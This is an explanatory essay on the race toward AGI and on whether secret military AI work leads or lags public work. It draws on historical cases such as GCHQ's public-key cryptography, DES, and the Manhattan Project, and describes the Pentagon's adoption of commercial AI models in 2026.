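# The race toward artificial general intelligence, and whether secret military work is ahead of or behind public knowledge

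## The racers, the goal and what it means to be secretly ahead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Companies, mainly in the United States and China, are trying to build it, and governments finance them, buy from them and worry about them. Much of this happens in public, but companies keep some of the models they train to themselves. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also run AI on classified networks, which are government computer networks cut off from the internet and open only to people with security clearance. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure who has the most capable system.

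Some people believe that a government must already have better AI than anything on sale, while others think no government could build it without the world noticing. Which view is right depends partly on what we mean by "AGI", "race" and "ahead", since each has several meanings.

### What counts as AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997, in an article on automated arms production and the dangers of new technology, but hardly anyone noticed. A group of researchers came up with it again in 2001 and 2002 while looking for a book title. They felt that "artificial intelligence" had come to cover even spam filters, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested the new name. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives this history and four current definitions that conflict.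 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI by economic value; the researcher François Chollet, by how efficiently a system learns; DeepMind, by a profile of cognitive abilities; and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, by how much a system speeds up research.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) probably has the most measurable definition, which is an AI with the breadth and depth of skill of a well-educated adult. Testers give the AI the kinds of tests psychologists use on people and combine the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. The tests are based on the abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has more evidence behind it than any other model of human cognition. A system has to reach the human level in every ability, so brilliance in mathematics cannot make up for a bad memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that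 the systems in the 2025 study know a great deal but fail because they are poor at storing long-term memories. The same paper notes that the definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. The newest model in the 2025 study was GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones, so the results don't apply to the systems of late 2026.

A looser definition gives the opposite answer. According to the blogger Tree of Woe, in *Well, That Happened Fast*, a comment in *Nature* in early 2026 defined AGI as able to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" and concluded that the problem of creating it "has been solved". Jerome Glenn's definition, in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (2023), requires considerably more. His AGI solves novel problems without special programming, searches for information worldwide, phones people to interview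 them, and keeps rewriting its own code to become smarter at an increasing rate. People still set its goals. Glenn uses the term artificial superintelligence for an AI that sets its own goals, beyond human understanding.

The definition of AGI matters when someone announces a winner. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of the AGI era. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. Huxiu reports that when Brockman was asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Huang had called AGI achieved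 earlier that year, by the modest standard of an AI agent creating a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

Astra's measured ability depends heavily on the test setup and the success rate required. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the goal itself. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard connecting software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. On long tasks, Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only about 70 minutes at 80%. An employer might call that a general worker if they could check every result, but probably not if they couldn't.

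Several companies have already achieved AGI under the *Nature* definition. The well-educated-adult definition requires full marks in every domain, and Glenn's also requires that the system improve itself without end. A claim that some state "secretly has AGI" means little until the speaker picks one of these definitions. It is easier to ask who had a particular capability, such as finding unknown flaws in software, and when they had it.

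### "Super intelligence" in US government documents

The vocabulary became more complicated in September 2026. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake and that he preferred "superintelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. A week later he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* carries the full text and describes the order's purpose as improving the technology's public image, at a time when 73% of respondents in one poll opposed a new data centre in their community.

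The order's third section defines SI as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so the new name doesn't reflect any change in what machines can do. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that this law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set. A program that forecasts late deliveries therefore now counts as "super intelligence". Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition for Congress.

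The armed forces quickly adopted the new term. *A ‘super’ rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) reports that in October the Navy ordered its use in correspondence, war-game documents and websites. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Marine Corps told its personnel that SI means the same technologies as before and that the rules on security, privacy and purchasing stay the same. It also reports that on 13 November the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, spoke of harnessing "sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority. Yet its programmes, open tenders and company partnerships continue unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The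 programmes include Maven, a targeting and intelligence system, and GenAI.mil, a platform through which service members use commercial AI models.

Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the government's usage more aspirational than accurate. The label "super intelligence" on a Pentagon programme in a budget or press release shows only that the programme involves AI of some kind.

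### Frontier models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so a model can be on the frontier one year and not the next. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. A Pentagon official used "frontier AI" for the companies that lead the development of the most advanced models. The official said the department wanted to draw on those companies' technology and talent, according to Task & Purpose's *The Pentagon is throwing $200 million at 'Grok for Government'*.

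A trained model consists of numbers called weights. GPT-3, a forerunner of the first ChatGPT, had 175 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, whether they trained it, bought it or stole it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others guard the weights closely and let customers use the model only over the internet.

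Compute means the chips used to train or run a model, and the computing work they do. Training a frontier model occupies very large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, in buildings that draw as much power as a town. Running the finished model for one user takes a tiny fraction of that compute, though serving millions of users takes a lot. Someone can copy a model file secretly, but the chips and buildings needed to produce it are expensive and hard to conceal. A government needs those chips and buildings for independent training, which means training its own frontier model from scratch. To adapt a company's model, it needs only the weights or the company's cooperation.

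### Where the list of racers comes from

The usual list of racers, made up of several governments, a set of companies and organised crime, owes much to a 2023 paper by Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a Washington think tank that surveys experts about the future. He wrote it for the European Commission, which was planning its research programme Horizon Europe, and the United Nations hosts a version. Glenn wrote that it was reasonable to assume a "Great AGI Race" was under way among governments and corporations.

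Glenn's evidence for the governments was thin. He cited President Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and China's 2017 national AI plan, which aims for international leadership by 2030. He noted that the Chinese plan does not mention AGI, but he pointed to phrases in it such as "key general technology system" and argued that, since narrow AI already existed, Putin and the Chinese planners must have had AGI in mind. That does not follow, because a government can want to lead in the AI that exists, and "general technology" may simply mean technology that many industries share. He included the EU and Japan partly because he thought their large brain-research projects added to the race.

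The list comes from a scenario, in a passage that looks back from an imagined future in which the world has agreed to govern AGI. It names the USA, China, the EU, Japan, Russia and Israel, along with OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain, Baidu, Meta AI, Alibaba "and others". Organised crime appears in a darker scenario, where treaties lack enforcement and countries, corporations and criminal groups develop different AGIs. Glenn's one argument for taking the criminals seriously was that they can afford some of the best software experts, but he did not report that any group had started work on AGI. He wrote that classified government funding for AGI "is unknown". The closest thing to a census was a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, but a count of projects doesn't show how far any of them had got.

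By the end of 2026, companies build the leading models and the world's best-funded military buys from them, so it is harder than it was in 2023 to picture governments and companies running side by side. Glenn's account has also changed. In a later essay, *Why AGI Should be the World’s Top Priority*, he still described nations and corporations putting speed before safety, and still worried about military development, but he now described organised crime as using AGI to attack power grids and banks, without suggesting that it would build its own. *Global AGI governance and the synthetic society* (The Millennium Project, 2026), a summary of an interview he gave that July, identifies the USA and China as the leaders and reports that Glenn sees early signs of superintelligence. His newest study, which The Millennium Project (2026) released in August, draws on interviews with 55 AI thinkers.

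Governments have described AI as a race more openly. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order on using AI to speed up science, the White House declared that America was in a race for global technology dominance in AI and called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. It compared the two in urgency and ambition, but announced the new effort publicly. At the UN in 2026, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". Neither statement defines what would count as winning. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes how the American fear of losing the lead shapes policy. A government can act on such a fear whether or not its rival is close.

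### Three ways to be ahead

Trump's "by a lot" could refer to the models that the public can use, the unreleased models that companies have trained and use internally, or what a state holds in secret. The countries could rank differently in each. Only the public models are open to general inspection, and independent testers can try and rank them.

Unreleased models exist. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an "internal model" had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Whether they can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Mondaq's *The Hornet Guide To AGI And AI Risk* recounts. Outsiders learned what the model could do but could not use it.

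State secrets are harder to define, because the secret could be a model the government trained itself, early or less restricted access to a company's model, or knowledge about a public model that the public does not have. The last of these is already American policy. A presidential order of June 2026 provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The testers may learn that a model can break into a certain kind of system and keep that secret, without the government having built anything.

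Three intervals help distinguish these cases. The secret lead is the time between someone reaching a capability in secret and someone reaching it in the open. The disclosure delay is the time between the secret achievement and the public learning of it. The military lag is the time between a capability becoming commercially available and armed forces using it.

| Year | Invented event |
|---|---|
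| 2030 | An intelligence agency's secret model can find flaws in any common operating system |
| 2033 | A company sells a model that can do the same |
| 2035 | The same country's army has the company's model in use |
| 2050 | The government declassifies the agency's work |

Here, the secret lead is three years, the military lag is two years and the disclosure delay is twenty years. The state is both ahead and behind because the agency shares its model with almost nobody, and the army has to wait for a product, a contract and a security approval like any other customer. A short lead can also occur with a long disclosure delay. British codebreakers secretly invented public-key cryptography only a few years before academics did, but the public didn't learn of their work until more than two decades later.

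An outside observer in 2040 could see that the company sold its model in 2033 and that the army was two years behind. She would probably conclude that the state trails industry. She would be right about the army, but she couldn't see that the agency was three years ahead. Evidence of a military lag is therefore only weak evidence against a secret lead, although it does refute the idea that everything military is advanced.

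Companies also have secret leads, though usually short ones. If a laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and no rival matches it in between, its secret lead and its disclosure delay are both six months. The two differed in the case of the Navier–Stokes announcement, because the public learned of the capability while the model stayed inside the company.

### Two opposed beliefs

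People who believe that governments must have something better point out that states have kept large technical achievements secret before, and that those who denied it at the time were wrong. Governments also have a plain motive, given how American leaders talk about China. As Glenn wrote, nobody outside knows the classified budget for AI. Unlike a company, a government can classify an invention, demand access to a model or recruit people who then may not speak about their work. People who hold this view give little weight to the absence of evidence, because they expect a competent secret programme to leave none.

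Sceptics reply that the money, chips and people a secret programme would need to match the companies would be visible. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubts that AGI is near, described the money riding on it as "literally a trillion dollar bet", as R&D World reports. The Pentagon's published AI contracts are far smaller. The four frontier awards of 2025 were worth at most $800 million in total, and an $821 million order in July 2026 went to integration work on a data platform, according to ExecutiveGov. A secret programme on the companies' scale would also need a great many advanced chips from a small number of suppliers, enough power to run them, and hundreds of researchers whose colleagues would notice their absence from the field. Secret agencies did once lead in cryptography, but that work needed mathematicians and comparatively modest machines.

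Neither argument is conclusive. Precedent shows that states can keep a secret, but not that they are keeping this one, and a theory that treats missing evidence as confirmation can't be disproved. The argument from scale assumes that a secret program would have to spend as much as the companies do to reach the same capability. A secret discovery that made training far cheaper would weaken that argument, though the discoverers would have had to outdo laboratories that employ much of the world's AI talent.

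The two camps also often mean different things by a government having a better model. The sceptics have a strong case against a government having trained a general frontier model on its own. Their case is much weaker against a government having a small model built for one military purpose, or a company's unreleased model running on a classified network without its usual restrictions. A government could get either today through a contract, without building a new data centre that would reveal it.

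## Codes, the atomic bomb and electronics: when secret work led and when it lagged

Dated documents that are now public let us calculate how long a state's secret lead lasted in a few technologies. In other well-documented cases, the armed forces of a rich country used older technology than civilians could buy.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Traditionally, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a secret key first. An army had to produce huge numbers of keys and get them safely to every unit. This was becoming a problem in the 1960s, when James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that everyone, himself included, thought it obvious that no message could be secure without a shared secret.

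Ellis changed his mind after reading a 1944 report from the Bell telephone company. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line to drown out the caller for anyone listening in. The receiver knows what the noise was and can subtract it, so the caller needs no key. This works because the receiver takes part in the encryption. Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way, and one night in bed he found a proof that they could.

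Ellis's proof, in a secret report of January 1970, uses three enormous look-up tables that anyone may own, including the enemy. The receiver picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender looks up that result together with her message in the second table and sends back what she finds. The receiver looks this up together with his random number in the third table and gets the message. An eavesdropper sees both transmissions but not the random number, and cannot work backwards to it if the tables are large and jumbled enough. Nobody could build tables of that size, so Ellis had shown only that the method was possible in principle.

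Clifford Cocks, a GCHQ mathematician, replaced the tables with arithmetic in November 1973. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers and reveals only their product. Take 3 and 11, which are far too small for real use, with the product 33. To send the message 2, the sender raises 2 to the power 33, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 8. The receiver uses the primes to work out the next step, which is to raise 8 to the power 7 and divide by 11, leaving a remainder of 2. He picks 7 because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10, which is 11 minus 1. A similar step with the other prime also leaves 2, and the only number below 33 that fits both results is 2, the message. An eavesdropper would have to split the product into its primes, and nobody knew a practical way to do that for very large primes.

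Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT wrote up essentially the same method in April 1977, and it became known as RSA after their initials. In their version the receiver chooses the power to which the sender raises the message, whereas Cocks always used the product itself. Ellis calls the differences superficial.

Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found another method. Two people openly agree on a small number x and a large number q. One picks a secret number a and the other a secret number b. They send each other the remainders of xᵃ and xᵇ after division by q. Each then raises the number they receive to their own secret power and takes the remainder again. Both end up with the remainder of xᵃᵇ, which they can use as an ordinary key although neither of them sent it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman put forward the general idea, which the outside world calls public-key cryptography,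 at a conference in June 1976 and published this exchange that November.

Ellis was therefore about six years and five months ahead of public researchers with the idea, and Cocks about three years and four months ahead with a working method. Williamson's lead is harder to measure. He described a more cumbersome scheme in January 1974 but wrote up the simple exchange only in August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman's paper came out. Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

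The public learned of this work in December 1997, shortly after Ellis died, when GCHQ published his account online. His idea had been secret for almost 28 years and Cocks's method for 24, and most of that time came after the lead had ended. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes an internal memorandum of October 1976 which concluded that the secret was out. GCHQ kept quiet for another 21 years. In 1982 Diffie took Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham and asked him how he had invented the technique. Ellis replied that Diffie had invented it, and added, "Who said I did?" Diffie later accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

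It is doubtful that the state gained much from its lead. Schneier (1998) argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ had the mathematics but missed its significance. The main benefit of public-key cryptography is that strangers can communicate securely, but soldiers rarely need to write to strangers, and an army passes keys down a chain of command. Schneier goes too far when he writes that the British did not see the technique as a way to manage keys, since Ellis started from that problem. But he also points out that they did not think of digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message. The first military device to use public-key cryptography, the STU-III, came only in the 1980s, long after academics had explained the technique. Ellis deliberately left applications out of his history, so there may have been earlier, undisclosed uses.

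### Differential cryptanalysis and the DES cipher

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between its cash machines and central computer. The resulting cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Because the NSA had advised IBM, many people suspected a hidden weakness.

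*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) finally gave the reasons. Don Coppersmith, who had been on the IBM team, revealed that by 1974 the team knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking method, and had designed DES to resist it.

DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes part of the message with part of the secret key and passes the result through eight small tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits (ones and zeros) into four. An attacker cannot follow one message far through the rounds, because the unknown key affects the input to every S-box. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker follows two messages at once and looks only at where they differ. DES mixes the same key into both messages, so this mixing doesn't change where they differ, just as adding the same amount to two numbers doesn't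 change the gap between them.

The input difference to an S-box makes some output differences much likelier than others, though it doesn't determine which one occurs. In the first S-box, for example, the input difference 110100 can produce only eight of the 16 possible output differences, and one of those eight occurs for eight of the 32 input pairs with that difference. The attacker strings likely differences together into a path through the rounds. He then gets the target machine to encrypt huge numbers of message pairs until one seems to have followed the path, and from that pair he can work out bits of the key.

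The IBM team made such paths very improbable. One of its rules was that no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so each S-box on a path produces the difference the attacker needs at most a quarter of the time. Other rules forced every path through an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round, or about 19 over the twelve rounds that the best attack has to cover. If the S-boxes behave independently, the chance that all 19 produce the needed differences is at most about one in 275 billion. The best attack of this kind needs about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

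IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. Publishing the design rules would have revealed the method, which works against many other ciphers, and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries. Walter Tuchman, another member of the team, recalled that they numbered their documents and locked them in safes, according to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*.

Outsiders worked out the method in steps. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against a cipher called FEAL, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. In July of that year, Biham and Shamir (1990) applied it to DES in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. They could break a version with eight rounds in a few minutes on a PC, and their attack was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds, one fewer than the real cipher has.

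The secret lead was therefore about 16 years, from 1974 to 1990, and the disclosure delay was 20 years. Both may be longer for the NSA, because the 1974 date is for IBM. The lead lasted until 1990 even though, from 1977, anyone could study DES and many people had a motive to look for its supposed weakness.

A company made the discovery, and the government asked it to keep quiet and helped with the design. According to an article in the SolarSPELL digital library, the NSA helped strengthen DES against every attack except trying all the keys, but also pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56 bits, which mostly helped whoever had the most computers, because it left 1/256 as many keys to try as 64 bits would have.

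### The atomic bomb and the missing physics papers

The Manhattan Project needed factories and more than 100,000 workers, whereas breaking codes on paper takes mathematicians and offices. But the secrecy began among a few physicists before the project existed.

In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing on whether splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction, so that Germany would not learn the results. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Fermi reluctantly went along with the majority, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused and in April published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. That paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

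The US government did little to help him. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists might censor themselves. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organised this by asking journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee of physicists before printing them. By the middle of 1940 the censorship was nearly complete. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, an early history of the project, also describes the failed pact and Breit's committee.

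Some of the withheld results were important. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which makes it suitable for a nuclear reactor. German scientists mismeasured carbon's absorption later in 1940 and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also split. The element was plutonium, which the United States used in the bomb it dropped on Nagasaki.

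The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov joined the air force after the German invasion of 1941, but he still looked for uranium research in foreign journals. Articles had appeared regularly before the war, and now there were none. He concluded that the work had become secret, and therefore that other countries were trying to build an atomic bomb, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. He wrote to scientists and officials in 1941 and 1942, and eventually to Stalin. On 28 September 1942 Stalin approved a resolution to resume research on uranium.

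The evidence that Flyorov's letter started the Soviet bomb programme is weak. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. The encyclopedia entry bases its view of the letters' importance on the recollections of Sergei Kaftanov, one of the officials who received them, and its bibliography lists an article about distorted published versions of the letters.

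Soviet leaders also had much better evidence from spies. In October 1941, one of the Cambridge Five, a British spy ring, sent Moscow the MAUD report, a classified British study of a uranium bomb, according to Readly's *The soviet union had invented the atomic bomb first?* (2024). Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British and Americans wanted to lure the Soviet Union into costly and useless research, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. The Wilson Center's summary of a letter to Beria from Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, credits both the scientists and the spies with moving Stalin to act, which is probably as much as anyone can say about why he did.

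Flyorov's inference was correct, but he could not have known from missing papers alone how far the Americans had got. US papers on uranium disappeared in mid-1940, when the government's uranium committee was almost inactive and physicists were running the censorship themselves. Someone who noticed the gap that summer and inferred a large American bomb project would have been wrong. The censorship was also public knowledge. TIME reported during the war that American scientific publications had accepted "voluntary censorship" and that *Physical Review*, the leading physics journal, had so little to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice.

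No one has ever built an atomic bomb in the open, so there is no date when public work caught up with secret work. The public learned of the weapon when Hiroshima was bombed, three weeks after the first test in July 1945. Some of the ideas behind it stayed secret for about five years. By the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had worked out in Britain that it was possible to separate enough of the right kind of uranium for a bomb. APS News (2024) describes an army statement of early 1946 that favoured releasing more of the wartime research.

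The United States built the first atomic bombs six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and its lead over the Soviet Union lasted about four years, until the first Soviet test (Goncharov and Ryabev, 2001, *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb*). Information about the American design helped the Soviet scientists, so wartime secrecy had worked much better against the American public than against the Soviet government. After the war the Soviet Union had trouble hiding its own programme, because it was recruiting German scientists and technicians. The CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes how American and British intelligence set out to learn who was hiring whom, and counted well over a hundred technicians for atomic work alone.

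### How military electronics fell behind

While the NSA and IBM kept their lead in code-breaking, the US armed forces fell behind in electronics. The Pentagon bought equipment to military specifications, which often set out exactly how suppliers had to make it. Such rules had made sense for products with no civilian equivalent. By the 1990s commercial technology was better in many areas, but suppliers still had to make separate military versions to meet the specifications.

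As Secretary of Defense, William Perry complained that weapons contained older technology than new commercial products did, and that military specifications had isolated the defence industry from the rest of American business (Los Angeles Times, *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement*). He said he had seen many chips that cost a few dollars commercially and $10 or $20 in the military version.

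Perry's order of 29 June 1994, the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), required the armed forces to use performance specifications for new systems. These state what a product must do and leave the supplier to decide how. Where that was impracticable, buyers had to use a civilian standard, and they could use a military specification only as a last resort, with a waiver. Perry added that the problem began before anyone wrote a specification, when the armed forces decided what they required.

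*Acquisition Reform* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, notes that the Defense Department had already been trying for more than 20 years to rely less on military specifications, with only modest success. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) reports that the department had spent two years working to eliminate more than 30,000 of these specifications. It quotes Perry as saying that the Pentagon could not afford to miss the advances that commercial industry was making every week. He did not say how many years behind the military was, so we cannot calculate the lag.

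### Was the NSA decades ahead?

People often claim that the NSA is 20 or 30 years ahead of public research. Those numbers may come from the dates of the cryptographic discoveries, which can be compared with those for the bomb.

| Capability | Reached in secret | Reached in the open | Disclosed | Secret lead | Disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | December 1997 | 6 years 5 months | Almost 28 years |
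| Cocks's method (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | December 1997 | 3 years 4 months | 24 years |
| Williamson's simple key exchange | August 1976, on paper | November 1976 | December 1997 | 3 months | 21 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 1994 | 16 years | 20 years |
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | Never | August 1945 | No end date | 3 weeks |

In cryptography, every figure of 20 years or more is a delay in disclosure, not a lead over public research. The longest measured secret lead is 16 years. GCHQ held the leads in public-key cryptography, which were much shorter. The NSA has sometimes claimed to have had public-key cryptography first, but Schneier noted in 1998 that nobody outside could tell whether it had learned of it from the British or the press. The article *Data Encryption Standard* quotes Schneier as saying that academics took two decades to see that the NSA's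 changes had made DES stronger. That is roughly how long it took for Coppersmith's explanation to appear, but academics had found the method itself, differential cryptanalysis, four years before that.

Outsiders were sometimes first. Ellis acknowledges that GCHQ had not anticipated the knapsack schemes, another type of public-key cryptography, although these proved weak. Another encyclopedia article titled *Data Encryption Standard* describes linear cryptanalysis as the best mathematical attack on DES as of 2008. It needs far fewer messages than the differential attack, and the attacker does not have to choose them. This suggests that IBM's designers did not know of it, though the NSA could have known and said nothing. Bomgardner reports that in 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler expected the agency's technical advantage to erode as others discovered ideas "which formerly were known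 (as we suppose) only to us".

The NSA may have had longer leads than these. We can measure a lead only once the secret is out, so the table omits discoveries that are still secret or that outsiders have not yet made. But the known cases support a lead of several years, and in one case 16, in a field that governments dominated. They give no reason to expect a lead of 20 or 30 years in every field.

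### When to expect a lead or a lag

The two cryptographic leads arose under similar conditions. Governments were the main employers and customers of cryptographers, so few people outside government might make the same discoveries. The work also needed few people and very little equipment. Ellis found his proof in bed, and Coppersmith names only ten developers of DES, apart from consultants. Outsiders also had little reason to look, and Ellis himself had seen no point in searching for something "so clearly impossible". Outsiders did study and suspect DES, however, so small numbers and secrecy can sometimes protect a lead even when people are looking.

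The atomic bomb required an enormous and visible effort. With the help of censorship, the United States hid it from most of the public during World War II, but not from Soviet spies. Unlike cryptography, electronics came to have a large civilian market, which gave commercial firms the money and customers to improve chips quickly while the Pentagon was still working through its specifications. The military is likely to lag wherever the commercial market is large and procurement is slow.

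AI today looks much more like electronics. Companies employ most of the leading researchers and sell to a huge civilian market. Thousands of people are trying to make the same discoveries because they expect AGI to be possible. A government that trained its own frontier model in secret would need a programme closer in scale to the Manhattan Project, which some people have proposed as a template for AGI, and would have to hide the work without wartime censorship. History therefore gives little support to the idea that a state is secretly far ahead in general AI, and some reason to expect armed forces to be behind.

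A small secret lead is much more plausible, because a few people could find a cheaper training method. But with so many others searching, the lead would probably last only months or a few years.

Alternatively, as the DES case suggests, a company might make the discovery and an intelligence agency might ask it to keep quiet. That became easier to imagine in 2026, when unreleased company models found weaknesses in encryption.

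## The United States: a military that buys its models from companies

The US armed forces and intelligence agencies get their most capable AI from companies, mostly the same ones that sell it to the public. Since 2025, official announcements, lawsuits and press reports have revealed a good deal about which models the government uses and on which networks, but much less about what it does with them. No public evidence suggests that the government has trained a model to rival the companies' best, though it could have kept such a model secret.

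### From Los Alamos to GenAI.mil

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative and armed security officers brought locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. *The classified frontier* (2026), an article in the newsletter Exponential View, reports that the briefcases contained the weights of o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. They had to deliver the weights in person because the laboratory's Venado supercomputer runs on a classified network with no internet connection. The laboratory could then use o3 without OpenAI seeing the questions. Outsiders therefore know which model Los Alamos received, but not how its scientists have used it.

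Most military staff had to wait for generative AI until December 2025, when the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil with a government version of Google's Gemini. Before that, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that some of them relied on what James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and other places.

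More than 1.3 million people had used the new platform by May 2026 and 1.7 million by early July, out of a workforce of just over 3 million. On 22 September Mazol still gave the figure of 1.7 million, and added that about half a million people used the platform nearly every day. A day later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, spoke of up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk. The total number of users since the platform opened cannot be smaller than the number in a single week, so Mazol's figure was probably out of date.

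GenAI.mil is mainly an office tool. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) gives one of the few measured examples of its use. Nine writers in an Army corps used the platform to produce a complete set of orders for an exercise in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The platform may handle sensitive but not classified information, and officials do not intend to use its models for combat. The large number of users is therefore evidence that the military has adopted commercial AI for paperwork, but it gives no indication of what the military has on its secret networks.

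### Models on secret and top-secret networks

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum that called for an "AI-first" fighting force. The memorandum has a classified annex, so outsiders have seen only part of the strategy.

Of the companies that first worked with the Pentagon on GenAI.mil, only Anthropic also had models in classified work. Military users used its Claude models through Maven, a targeting and intelligence system that the data company Palantir supplies. By March, some companies' models were helping to analyse targets in Iran, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

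On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Reflection is a young company that Nvidia backs. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's security grade for secret data in the cloud, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the grade above it.

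Signing an agreement did not mean that a company's model was already running. According to a Pentagon spokesperson quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some of the eight had contracts and others were still settling the details. The department did not say when the models would be available or what it was paying. Nearly five months later, Mazol still said the department was "going to" extend frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks. He also mentioned special access programmes, which are projects so sensitive that a top-secret clearance alone is not enough for access.

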